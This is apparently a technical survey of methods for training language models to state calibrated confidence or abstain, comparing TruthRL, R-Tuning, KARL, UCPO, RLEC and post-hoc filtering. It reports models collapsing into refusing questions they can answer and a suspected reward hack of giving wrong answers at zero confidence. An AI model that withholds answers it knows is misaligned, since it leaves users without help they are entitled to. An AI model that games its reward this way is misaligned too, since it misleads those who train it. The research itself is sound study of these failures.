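From a single answer and its confidence score, a reader can learn how likely that answer is to be wrong, but not which other answers might be right. A doctor with incomplete test results would rather have a list of possible diagnoses. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), by several members of the MIT group, extends RLCR by training the model to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier scores.

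They trained Qwen3-8B on a dataset of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be acceptable. The multi-answer model found an average of 0.77 acceptable diagnoses per case, while three separate answers from ordinary RLCR contained 0.65, partly because they often repeated each other. Both models' top answers were very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 for the multi-answer model and 0.02 for ordinary RLCR. But the multi-answer model's top answer was right in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR.

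The extension worked badly on HotpotQA questions with missing evidence. Each question has only one right answer, and the model's three answers included it less than 30% of the time, so the three confidences should usually have added up to far less than 100%. Instead, the model tended to make them add up to 100%. The ECE of its top answer was 0.31, against 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Accurate confidences would have earned a higher reward, but Puri and colleagues found that the model's habit of making its confidences add up to 100% was so strong that it never explored its way out of it during training.

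### Other models and larger ones

Damani and colleagues repeated their HotpotQA experiment with two other models of similar size. On OLMo-2-7B, ECE was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with correctness-only training, which is close to the original result. The improvement was much smaller on the newer Qwen3-8B, where ECE was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 without it. On unfamiliar tasks, Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.17 with RLCR and 0.29 without it. The two training methods differed in accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in every comparison.

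There is less evidence for larger models. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-32B with a confidence reward based on the absolute difference instead of the Brier score. The reward greatly reduced ECE on this model and on models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, while training on correctness alone slightly improved calibration or made it worse. The largest open models are still far larger, with hundreds of billions of parameters.

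Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models are more prone to reward hacking, giving wrong answers with zero confidence when the reward allows it. The limited evidence points the other way, since the log score ruined a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with gaps and barely harmed a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a similar dataset. But the two groups used different training set-ups, and Tan and colleagues tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

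## Rewarding the answer "I don't know"

When a model states its confidence, the user has to decide what to do with a doubtful answer. A developer can instead train the model to answer when it is likely to be right and otherwise say "I don't know". TruthRL, the best-known method of this kind, uses a ternary reward. An older method, R-Tuning, uses supervised fine-tuning.

### R-Tuning and its ageing labels

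Zhang and colleagues introduced R-Tuning in 2024. The developer asks the model every training question and changes the label to "I don't know" where the model answers wrongly, keeping the correct answer as the label for the rest. The model then trains on these labels. For comparison, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a strict version that changed a question's label only if all 256 sampled responses were wrong.

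The labels are based on what the model could answer before training, so a question it has since learned to answer may still be labelled "I don't know". When Wei and colleagues added such labels to TruthRL, rewarding the model for abstaining on questions it had failed 256 times, its average score on four benchmarks fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to labels that no longer matched what the model could answer.

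R-Tuning on one kind of question can also make a model abstain on other kinds, even when it could answer them. After R-Tuning on factual questions, a model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got 2.4% right. With prompting alone, the same model got 83.0% right.

### One abstention and one error

TruthRL scores the model's current responses, so it has no labels that can go out of date. It gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, and trains the model with GRPO.

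Suppose a group contains two responses, an abstention and an error. Under a binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, both earn −1. The group's average is also −1, so both advantages are zero and the update doesn't favor abstaining over guessing. Under the ternary reward, the abstention earns 0 and the error earns −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the error has an advantage of −1.

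If the other response had been right, the rewards would have been 0 and +1, and the abstention would have had an advantage of −1. In a larger group, an abstention earns more than the average reward exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The ternary reward can therefore encourage abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones without anyone labelling the questions by difficulty.

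### The threshold behind the reward

An answer with probability p of being right earns, on average,

$$p\cdot(+1) + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p-1$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p is above 0.5, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out. If abstaining earns a instead of 0, answering pays when 2p − 1 is greater than a, which means

$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

If abstaining scores a = −0.5, the threshold is 0.25. An answer that is 40% likely to be right scores −0.2 on average, so answering is better than abstaining. If a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. An answer that is 70% likely to be right scores 0.4 on average, so abstaining is better. This is Kalai and colleagues' threshold penalty on a different scale. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining creates the same incentives as no reward for abstaining and a penalty of 3 points per error.

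### TruthRL's results

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and on three question sets not used in training: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The models answered with and without retrieved documents. The main measure is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0.

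The table gives Llama's results on CRAG with documents. RLKF is an earlier method that trains on preferences among right answers, abstentions and errors. The comparison also included ordinary training on human preferences and fine-tuning on the model's own successful reasoning, both of which scored well below TruthRL.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
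| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 18.9 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Compared with training on the binary reward, TruthRL halved the errors but lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method got right, it abstained on 84.5%, while the model trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

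Across the four benchmarks, TruthRL raised Llama's average score from −16.4 to 25.6 with documents and from −20.9 to 10.5 without them. Qwen's score also improved in both settings, but without documents its accuracy fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, both TruthRL models still scored below zero with and without documents, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored slightly higher.

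### Changing the abstention reward

Wei and colleagues trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and it abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions, respectively. They conclude that 0 is the best setting because it gave the highest score, but that score counts an abstention as 0. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained at 0.5 would score higher, with 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained at 0.

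Adjusting the reward for "I don't know" controls abstention less reliably in other models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the same reward for Qwen3-4B and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams.

| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
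|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0.0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. Neither model abstained at this setting. As the reward rose, Qwen's abstention rate increased in steps, while Granite's jumped from 7% to 78% before the model stopped answering altogether. Granite's jump is far too large to be noise, but differences of a few percentage points mean little because the test set had only about 100 questions.

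On MATH, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, Granite instead almost never said "I don't know" before training. There were hardly any abstentions to reward, and it never abstained after training. When Jha and colleagues gave it an R-Tuning warm-up, it abstained on 44.4% of problems at an abstention reward of −0.5 and on 96.1% at a reward of 0. After the same warm-up on MedMCQA, abstention stayed between 4% and 8% at every reward they tried.

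### The drift into abstaining

Granite's collapse is the main failure of this kind of training. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) reproduced it with TruthRL's reward on NaturalQuestions. In the paper's main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B ended up abstaining on 83.0% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B and a small batch size, training quickly reached 100% abstention. At that point every response earns the same reward, so GRPO has no signal to make the model start answering again.

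Gao and colleagues trace the drift to groups that contain only errors and abstentions, which are common early in training on hard questions. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of the abstention reward cancels out in these groups. If seven of eight responses are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.5, 0 or −0.9. Lowering the abstention reward therefore does not slow the drift in these groups, as long as it stays above the reward for an error.

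The same cancellation occurs once a model rarely answers. If seven of eight responses abstain and one answers, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for errors. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this effectively resets the penalty to 1. A developer who sets the penalty at 4.5 points per error wants the model to answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but here GRPO pushes it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The answer rate on questions between these two thresholds then depends on the group size, not the penalty.

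### Why the model does not recover

Che and colleagues also found a cause that does not depend on GRPO. They describe the choice to answer by a score v, which the logistic function σ turns into a probability of answering, σ(v). Many training set-ups also include an anchor, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, to stop the policy from drifting too far. For a single question, training changes v at the rate

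$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

Here m is the average score for answering, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of the anchor. The factor in front is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. It multiplies both the reward and the anchor, so as the model stops answering, the pull back towards the starting model weakens along with the reward signal.

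This explains slow recovery, but not why a model would stop answering questions it knows. If each question had its own v, training would settle close to the correct threshold, but in a real network questions share parameters. When answering everything would lose points on average, training on the many questions not worth answering lowers the shared tendency to answer, even for questions the model knows. The average training reward still rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

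To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia, built so that answering every question would lose points. They tracked 500 held-out easy questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, although the model still got 94–97% right when forced to answer. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that training on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as quickly, then began again after more than 6,000 steps, though this was a single run.

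Because the researchers designed the mixture to cause a collapse, the experiment is not evidence of how common collapses are. Their condition for collapse fits the other results well. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the MedMCQA questions right, so at an abstention reward of 0 it would have lost points by answering everything. Qwen3-4B got 67.5% right, and at all four rewards it would have scored higher by answering everything than by always abstaining. On CRAG with documents, where TruthRL succeeded, Llama started with more right answers than wrong ones. The condition is necessary for collapse but does not guarantee it. When Qwen2.5-7B answered CRAG questions from memory, it began with far more wrong answers than right ones, yet it still answered a third of the questions after TruthRL training.

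Che and colleagues prove that discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones, as a variant of GRPO called DAPO does, cannot prevent the collapse. The discarded groups had no reward signal anyway, so the average update per sampled response stays the same. Preventing the collapse requires changing the reward or the way training turns rewards into advantages.

### KARL: judging what the model knows as it trains

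KARL changes the reward according to the current group of responses. If at least one response is right, the question counts as known, so right answers get +1 and both errors and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and errors get −1. KARL applies R-Tuning's idea but updates the labels at every step.

On its own, this reward still encourages abstention in groups that contain only errors and abstentions, so Gao and colleagues train in two stages. In the first stage, half the questions use a plain binary reward, which gives no signal for such groups, and the model has time to improve its answers. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. When every first-stage question used the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

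| NaturalQuestions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompting only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama, TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen, prompting only | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL cut errors sharply on both models without losing right answers, and this is its best-supported result. Whether it beats TruthRL depends on how heavily errors are penalised. KARL leads on the reliability score that Gao and colleagues use, which penalises heavy abstention. If each error subtracts one point, KARL leads 26.0 to 23.4 on Llama but trails 2.1 to 6.8 on Qwen.

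The reward causes the extra errors, because one lucky answer is enough to make a question count as known. If a group has eight responses and the other seven all attempt an answer, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when p, the probability that an attempt is correct, is below about 0.2. TruthRL's threshold is 0.5, so KARL trains the model to attempt an answer more often than TruthRL does.

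### UCPO: separating abstentions from answers

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give wrong answers a reward of 0, right answers 1 and abstentions a fixed value in between. Llama-3.1-8B, which initially got 19% of the mathematics problems right, came to abstain 100% of the time during training when the reward for abstaining was 0.5 or more. Qwen3-8B got about three-quarters of the same problems right and hardly learned to abstain. The cause is that each response's reward is compared with a shared group average. When most answers are right, an abstention falls below that average, even on a question the model still sometimes gets wrong.

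UCPO therefore compares right and wrong answers only with each other. An abstention's advantage is the right answers' advantage multiplied by

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}(1-P_u) - \frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}P_u$$

where P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is about 0.42, and training encourages abstaining. With one right answer, two wrong ones and five abstentions, it is about −0.10, and training discourages it. This counterweight is what keeps abstention from taking over. When the researchers removed the adjustment, Llama abstained on about 80% of questions.

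UCPO also discards any group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. This removes the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the drift, but the model then gets no direct training to abstain on questions it always gets wrong.

On mathematics, UCPO raised Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered from 19.1% to 28.5%, and raised an F1 score that also accounts for unanswered questions from 19.1 to 22.7. With a fixed reward of 0.5, the F1 score was 9.0. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy on answered questions was 58.6% with UCPO and 49.3% with ordinary GRPO, but the F1 score fell from 49.3 to 43.1. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the F1 score fell partly because abstaining gives up the points from lucky guesses.

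### TIAR: adjusting the advantage afterwards

TIAR keeps TruthRL's reward and GRPO's normalisation, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempted answers that were correct. The added term ranges from 1 when every attempt failed to −1 when every attempt succeeded. Pan and colleagues first tried putting this term into the reward, but that shifted the group average, weakened the signal for rare correct answers and lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

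The adjustment changes sign at p̂ = 0.5, the threshold TruthRL already had, so it mainly strengthens the existing signal. It also adds the most in groups of errors and abstentions, where Gao and colleagues would want less pressure.

The evidence for TIAR is thin. AbstentionBench is a collection of questions that a model often should not answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. TIAR had a better abstention score than TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 datasets in this benchmark. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would do at least this well about 36% of the time, and each result comes from a single training run. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best scores in five of six categories, but in the table of representative datasets, one per category, it is in sole first place on one dataset for Llama and two for Qwen.

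### Reinforced Hesitation: one policy for each cost of error

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train a family of policies, whereas the other repairs aim for a single good balance. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses Kalai and colleagues' threshold penalty as the training reward. An error subtracts λ points, which puts the threshold at λ/(1+λ). The method uses a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty does not cancel out.

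They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With λ = 0, about 15% of answers were wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 but fell back to 10% by step 300, so an early surge in abstention can be temporary. With λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and did not recover.

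No policy was best at every error penalty. The policy trained with λ = 0 scored 0.84 per puzzle when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error deducted 20 points. The policy trained with λ = 10 scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. The best-supported result outside puzzles comes from MATH, where raising λ from 0 to 10 cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% but raised abstention from near zero to 34.4%.

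Training several policies takes a lot of compute, but a single policy given the penalty in its prompt adjusted to it only weakly. A developer can combine the policies by querying the most cautious one first and, whenever a policy abstains, passing the puzzle to a less cautious one. This chain gets 88.1% of the puzzles right with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and is scored on correctness and confidence, much as in RLCR, and the developer applies a confidence threshold only in deployment. On the mixture that had silenced the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and coverage from 47% to about 80%. They read confidence from the model's internal state and did not test confidence stated in words. Mohamadi and colleagues tested stated confidence on MATH, where a thresholded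 version of RLCR matched Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty and scored lower when they did.

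## Learning to abstain compared with filtering answers afterwards

If a developer can apply a confidence threshold after the model has answered, as Che and colleagues propose, there may be little reason to train the model to say "I don't know". Two studies from October 2026 directly compare abstention training with filtering answers afterwards. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three abstention-trained models with filters at equal coverage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of reinforcement learning with a filter trained to recognise right answers. Filtering did better in both studies, but its lead over TruthRL in the first was narrow, and the second used a small training budget.

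### Matched coverage

Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, and the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also be 99% right if it gave only the answers it was most confident in.

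Any single score over all questions must give abstentions a value. An abstention counts as a wrong answer in accuracy, as a right answer in the hallucination rate, and as halfway between the two in TruthRL's score of right minus wrong answers. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random.

Zhang and colleagues compare risk, the share of answers that are wrong, at matched coverage. A trained model usually has one level of coverage, while a filter can be set to any level by changing its threshold. They therefore count the questions the trained model answers and release the same number of the filtered model's most confident answers. If TruthRL answers 727 of 1,000 questions, they release the filtered model's 727 most confident answers.

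### Splitting risk into answering and distinguishing

At a fixed coverage, a method can reduce errors by answering better or by withholding more of the answers that would have been wrong. For example, a starting model might answer 40 of 100 questions wrongly. Training corrects 8 of these answers but makes 3 right answers wrong, a net gain of 5. The trained model also abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which the starting model had answered wrongly. That leaves 40 − 5 − 24 = 11 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 15.7%.

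In general, if the starting model's error rate is r₀ and the coverage is c, the risk is

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Answering ability (G_ans) is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, here 5/70. Distinguishing ability (G_dis) is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong, here 24/30, or 80%.

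A filter on the starting model can withhold answers but not change them, so its G_ans is zero. With the same 80% distinguishing ability, it would leave 16 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 22.9%. It would match the trained model's 11 errors only if 29 of the 30 answers it withheld were wrong.

The equation is exact, but whether an abstention counts as good depends on the starting model's answer. If training taught the model the answer to a question it used to get wrong, and it abstained anyway, the abstention still counts as good. G_dis is therefore an imperfect measure of how well a trained model's abstentions match what it can now answer correctly.

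### Four ways to estimate confidence

A filter is only as good as its estimate of which answers are right. Zhang and colleagues tried four estimators.

The confidence score that takes the least compute is the average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer. For P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model receives a new prompt with the question and its own answer, and must judge whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

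Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The researchers sampled ten more answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. If a share p_c of the answers falls into group c, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If a model answers the same question ten times and all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If seven answers share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, the entropy is about 0.80, which indicates lower confidence. The method needs no labelled answers, but it takes several times as much computation as answering once, and it misses errors that the model makes every time.

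The fourth estimator is a probe like the one Damani and colleagues compared with RLCR, applied here at the end of the model's response. It needs training on answers labelled right or wrong, but adds very little computation once trained.

### Where TruthRL's advantage comes from

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The models had no retrieved documents. The table compares TruthRL with filters applied to the same starting models at the same coverage.

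| Method | Answering ability, mean of nine settings | Distinguishing ability, mean of nine settings | Distinguishing ability, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, log-probability | 0% | 59.47% | 43.75% |
| Filter, P(True) | 0% | 74.84% | 75.42% |
| Filter, semantic entropy | 0% | 84.64% | 86.83% |
| TruthRL | 5.07% | 84.29% | 86.23% |

(The published means for the filters' answering ability are up to 0.04%, because repeated runs of the same model differed slightly.)

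Semantic entropy matched TruthRL at choosing when to abstain. TruthRL looks much better than a log-probability filter, but log-probability is a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-7B initially got about 40% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, so withholding answers at random would have given a distinguishing ability of about 40%, and log-probability reached only 43.75%.

TruthRL still had lower risk in this setting, 16.2% against 22.1% for the semantic entropy filter. The whole difference came from TruthRL's better answers, which lowered its risk by 6.1 percentage points. The filter was slightly better at choosing which answers to withhold, which narrowed the gap by 0.2 points.

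Wei and colleagues say that TruthRL makes models effective at recognising the boundaries of their knowledge. These results are compatible with that claim, but the starting models' sampled answers already showed those boundaries about as well. TruthRL also improved the answers themselves, which the filter did not do.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

Another approach is to train the model only for accuracy, then use a filter to decide which answers to release. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They trained the same starting models on the same questions with GRPO, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The next table gives mean risk over the nine settings, with a probe as the filter. Risk in each row is measured at the coverage of the abstention-trained model named in that row, and the TruthRL row averages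 over abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

| Compared with | Risk of that method | Filter on the starting model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |

TAPS had a mean risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than even a filter on the untrained model, so their abstention training had no clear benefit on these questions. UCPO did especially badly on PopQA, where on Qwen3-8B it answered 41% of the questions and got 72% of those answers wrong. UCPO learns nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong, which may be why it kept attempting questions it could not answer.

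TruthRL comes much closer to TAPS and seems roughly equal to it on two of the three models. Overall, TAPS had 1.5 points lower mean risk and won 17 of 27 comparisons, but all the advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the one model that used its native reasoning mode. On that model, TAPS won all nine comparisons and its risk was 5.05 points lower on average. On the other two, it won eight of eighteen and its mean risk was 0.30 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons are also not fully independent, because they cover three similar versions of TruthRL in each of nine settings. With semantic entropy instead of the probe, TAPS's overall advantage shrinks to 0.17 points.

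Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, and lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with filters on untrained models. But on Llama, it often made three confidence signals (log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy) considerably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was less affected, probably because the researchers refitted it to each trained model. A developer who trains a model further should therefore also refit the filter.

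One can also filter TruthRL's answers. On Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes beat TAPS when both answered few questions, but TAPS did better near TruthRL's original coverage. On TriviaQA, the two performed almost the same. Filtering cannot raise TruthRL's coverage, because TruthRL produces no answer to release when it abstains.

### Adjusting coverage after training

With TAPS, one model can serve both a medical product that needs few errors and a trivia game that needs many answers, because only the threshold changes. Zhang and colleagues found that even retraining with TruthRL gave them little such control. In eight of nine settings, raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 changed coverage by less than five points. In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B answered almost every question when an abstention earned −1, the same as an error. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, and raising the reward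 further made little difference.

The jump probably occurs because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the abstention reward in groups made up of errors and abstentions. Control over abstention isn't always this poor, since Wei and colleagues' own model abstained steadily more across the range of rewards that the nine settings covered.

A model can, however, learn to adjust its coverage on request. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains one with RLEC, in which the prompt states a target p for the share of answers that should be right. Wu and colleagues had tried stating a target in 2025, but their model's behaviour hardly changed with it. The 2026 paper attributes this failure to the same division by the standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the division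 cancelled out the size of the error penalty, which depended on p.

RLEC removes the division. This creates a new problem, because the threshold penalty p/(1−p) is 9 at a target of 0.9 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. A few questions with high targets can then dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by a factor that shrinks as p rises:

$$R_{\text{right}} = (1-p)^b,\qquad R_{\text{wrong}} = -p(1-p)^{b-1},\qquad R_{\text{abstain}} = 0$$

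When p = 0.9 and b = 0, the reward is 1 for a right answer and −9 for an error. Setting b to 1 changes these to 0.1 and −0.9. The ratio is the same, so the expected reward for answering is still positive exactly when the chance of being right exceeds p. With b fixed at 0, abstention fluctuated sharply during training, and with b fixed at 1, the model did not learn to distinguish between targets. RLEC raises b from 0 to 1 as training proceeds.

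On Qwen3-4B, raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% increased the average abstention rate across eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%. The share of answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points below the highest target. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, even the 30-billion-parameter version fell short of the target by an average of 37 points, as did RLCR with an outside threshold.

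RLEC shows that a trained policy's coverage need not be fixed, but not that training is better than filtering at choosing which questions to answer. At matched coverage, the 30-billion-parameter RLEC model's risk was close to that of RLCR with an outside threshold. It was slightly lower when all questions were weighted equally and slightly higher when all benchmarks were. RLEC could reach lower coverage and responded to targets 0.01 apart, whereas RLCR stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1.

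### Four trained policies and a learned selector

Terven and colleagues worked with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and a much smaller training budget. Their score uses a threshold τ stated in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 − τ, an error loses τ and an abstention earns 0. This is Kalai and colleagues' threshold penalty, rescaled.

They trained four policies (arms A to D) with reinforcement learning, using thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The model wrote eight responses each time it was given a question. Each response's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other seven, without dividing by the standard deviation.

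| Arm | Comparison groups | Thresholds shown with each question | Threshold used in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two groups of four | One, repeated | The one in the prompt |
| B | One group of eight | One, repeated | The one in the prompt |
| C | One group of eight | All three | The one in the prompt |
| D | One group of eight | All three | Always 0.75 |

The alternative left the answering model unchanged and filtered its answers. The simpler of the two filters used the model's P(True) score, converted to a probability with 500 labelled TriviaQA answers. For the other filter, the learned selector, the researchers trained a small add-on to Qwen3-14B to predict whether a proposed answer to a question was right. They trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and calibrated it on the 500 questions used for the first filter. Each filter released an answer only if the estimated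 probability that it was right exceeded τ.

The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the policies had not seen in training. The table averages over both thresholds and, for trained methods, three training runs. Scores are per 100 questions.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered | Wrong among answers | NQ-Open score | Answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
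| Arm A | −0.94 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.81 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Arm B | −0.12 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.56 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Arm C | 0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Arm D | −2.67 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.69 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| P(True) filter | 2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

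On TriviaQA, the selector had an average coverage of 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for the P(True) filter, and an average error rate of 14.5%, compared with 23.0%. Its score was better in all three runs. The average error rates were measured at different coverage, and most of the increase in coverage came from τ = 0.85, where the P(True) filter released two answers out of 2,000. At τ = 0.65, where coverage was nearly equal, the P(True) filter answered 40.2% of questions with an error rate of 23.0%, and the selector answered about 41% with an error rate of 16.2%.

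The selector did better than P(True) because it learned to rank the answers better. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for P(True). Seeing more labels does not fully explain this advantage. Using the same 8,000 labelled answers to rescale the P(True) score barely changed the result, because rescaling keeps the answers in the same order.

All four arms learned to abstain far more than the prompted model, which brought their scores close to zero. Larger groups (B against A), varied thresholds (C against B) and a reward tied to the prompt (C against D) each improved the score on average, but each worsened it in at least one of the three runs, and all the confidence intervals included zero. Arm B happened to answer almost the same share of TriviaQA questions as the selector, but 25.7% of its answers were wrong, compared with 14.5% of the selector's.

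Changing the threshold in the prompt had little effect on the policies. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about two points in arm C and by slightly more in arm D, whose reward did not depend on the threshold in the prompt. Terven and colleagues attribute this partly to groups in which every response is an answer. In those groups, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward removes the change.

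This is weak evidence against abstention training in general, because each policy trained on only 504 questions, whereas the selector used 2,000, and all the experiments ran on a single small machine. Each policy still took about two hours to train, whereas each selector took less than 40 minutes, plus the time to generate its training answers. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL for eight passes over up to 10,000 questions, and it beat filters applied to the untrained model.

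### Checking the graders

Both studies depend on automatic grading, which can mark correct answers wrong. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer after minor clean-up. They then audited 150 responses by having ChatGPT propose a label for each and one person review it, without seeing the automatic grade or which method had produced the response. The audit confirmed all 64 responses that the grader had marked right, but found that 40 of those it had marked wrong were also correct. The researchers chose the sample to include different kinds of response, so these counts do not give the grader's overall error rate.

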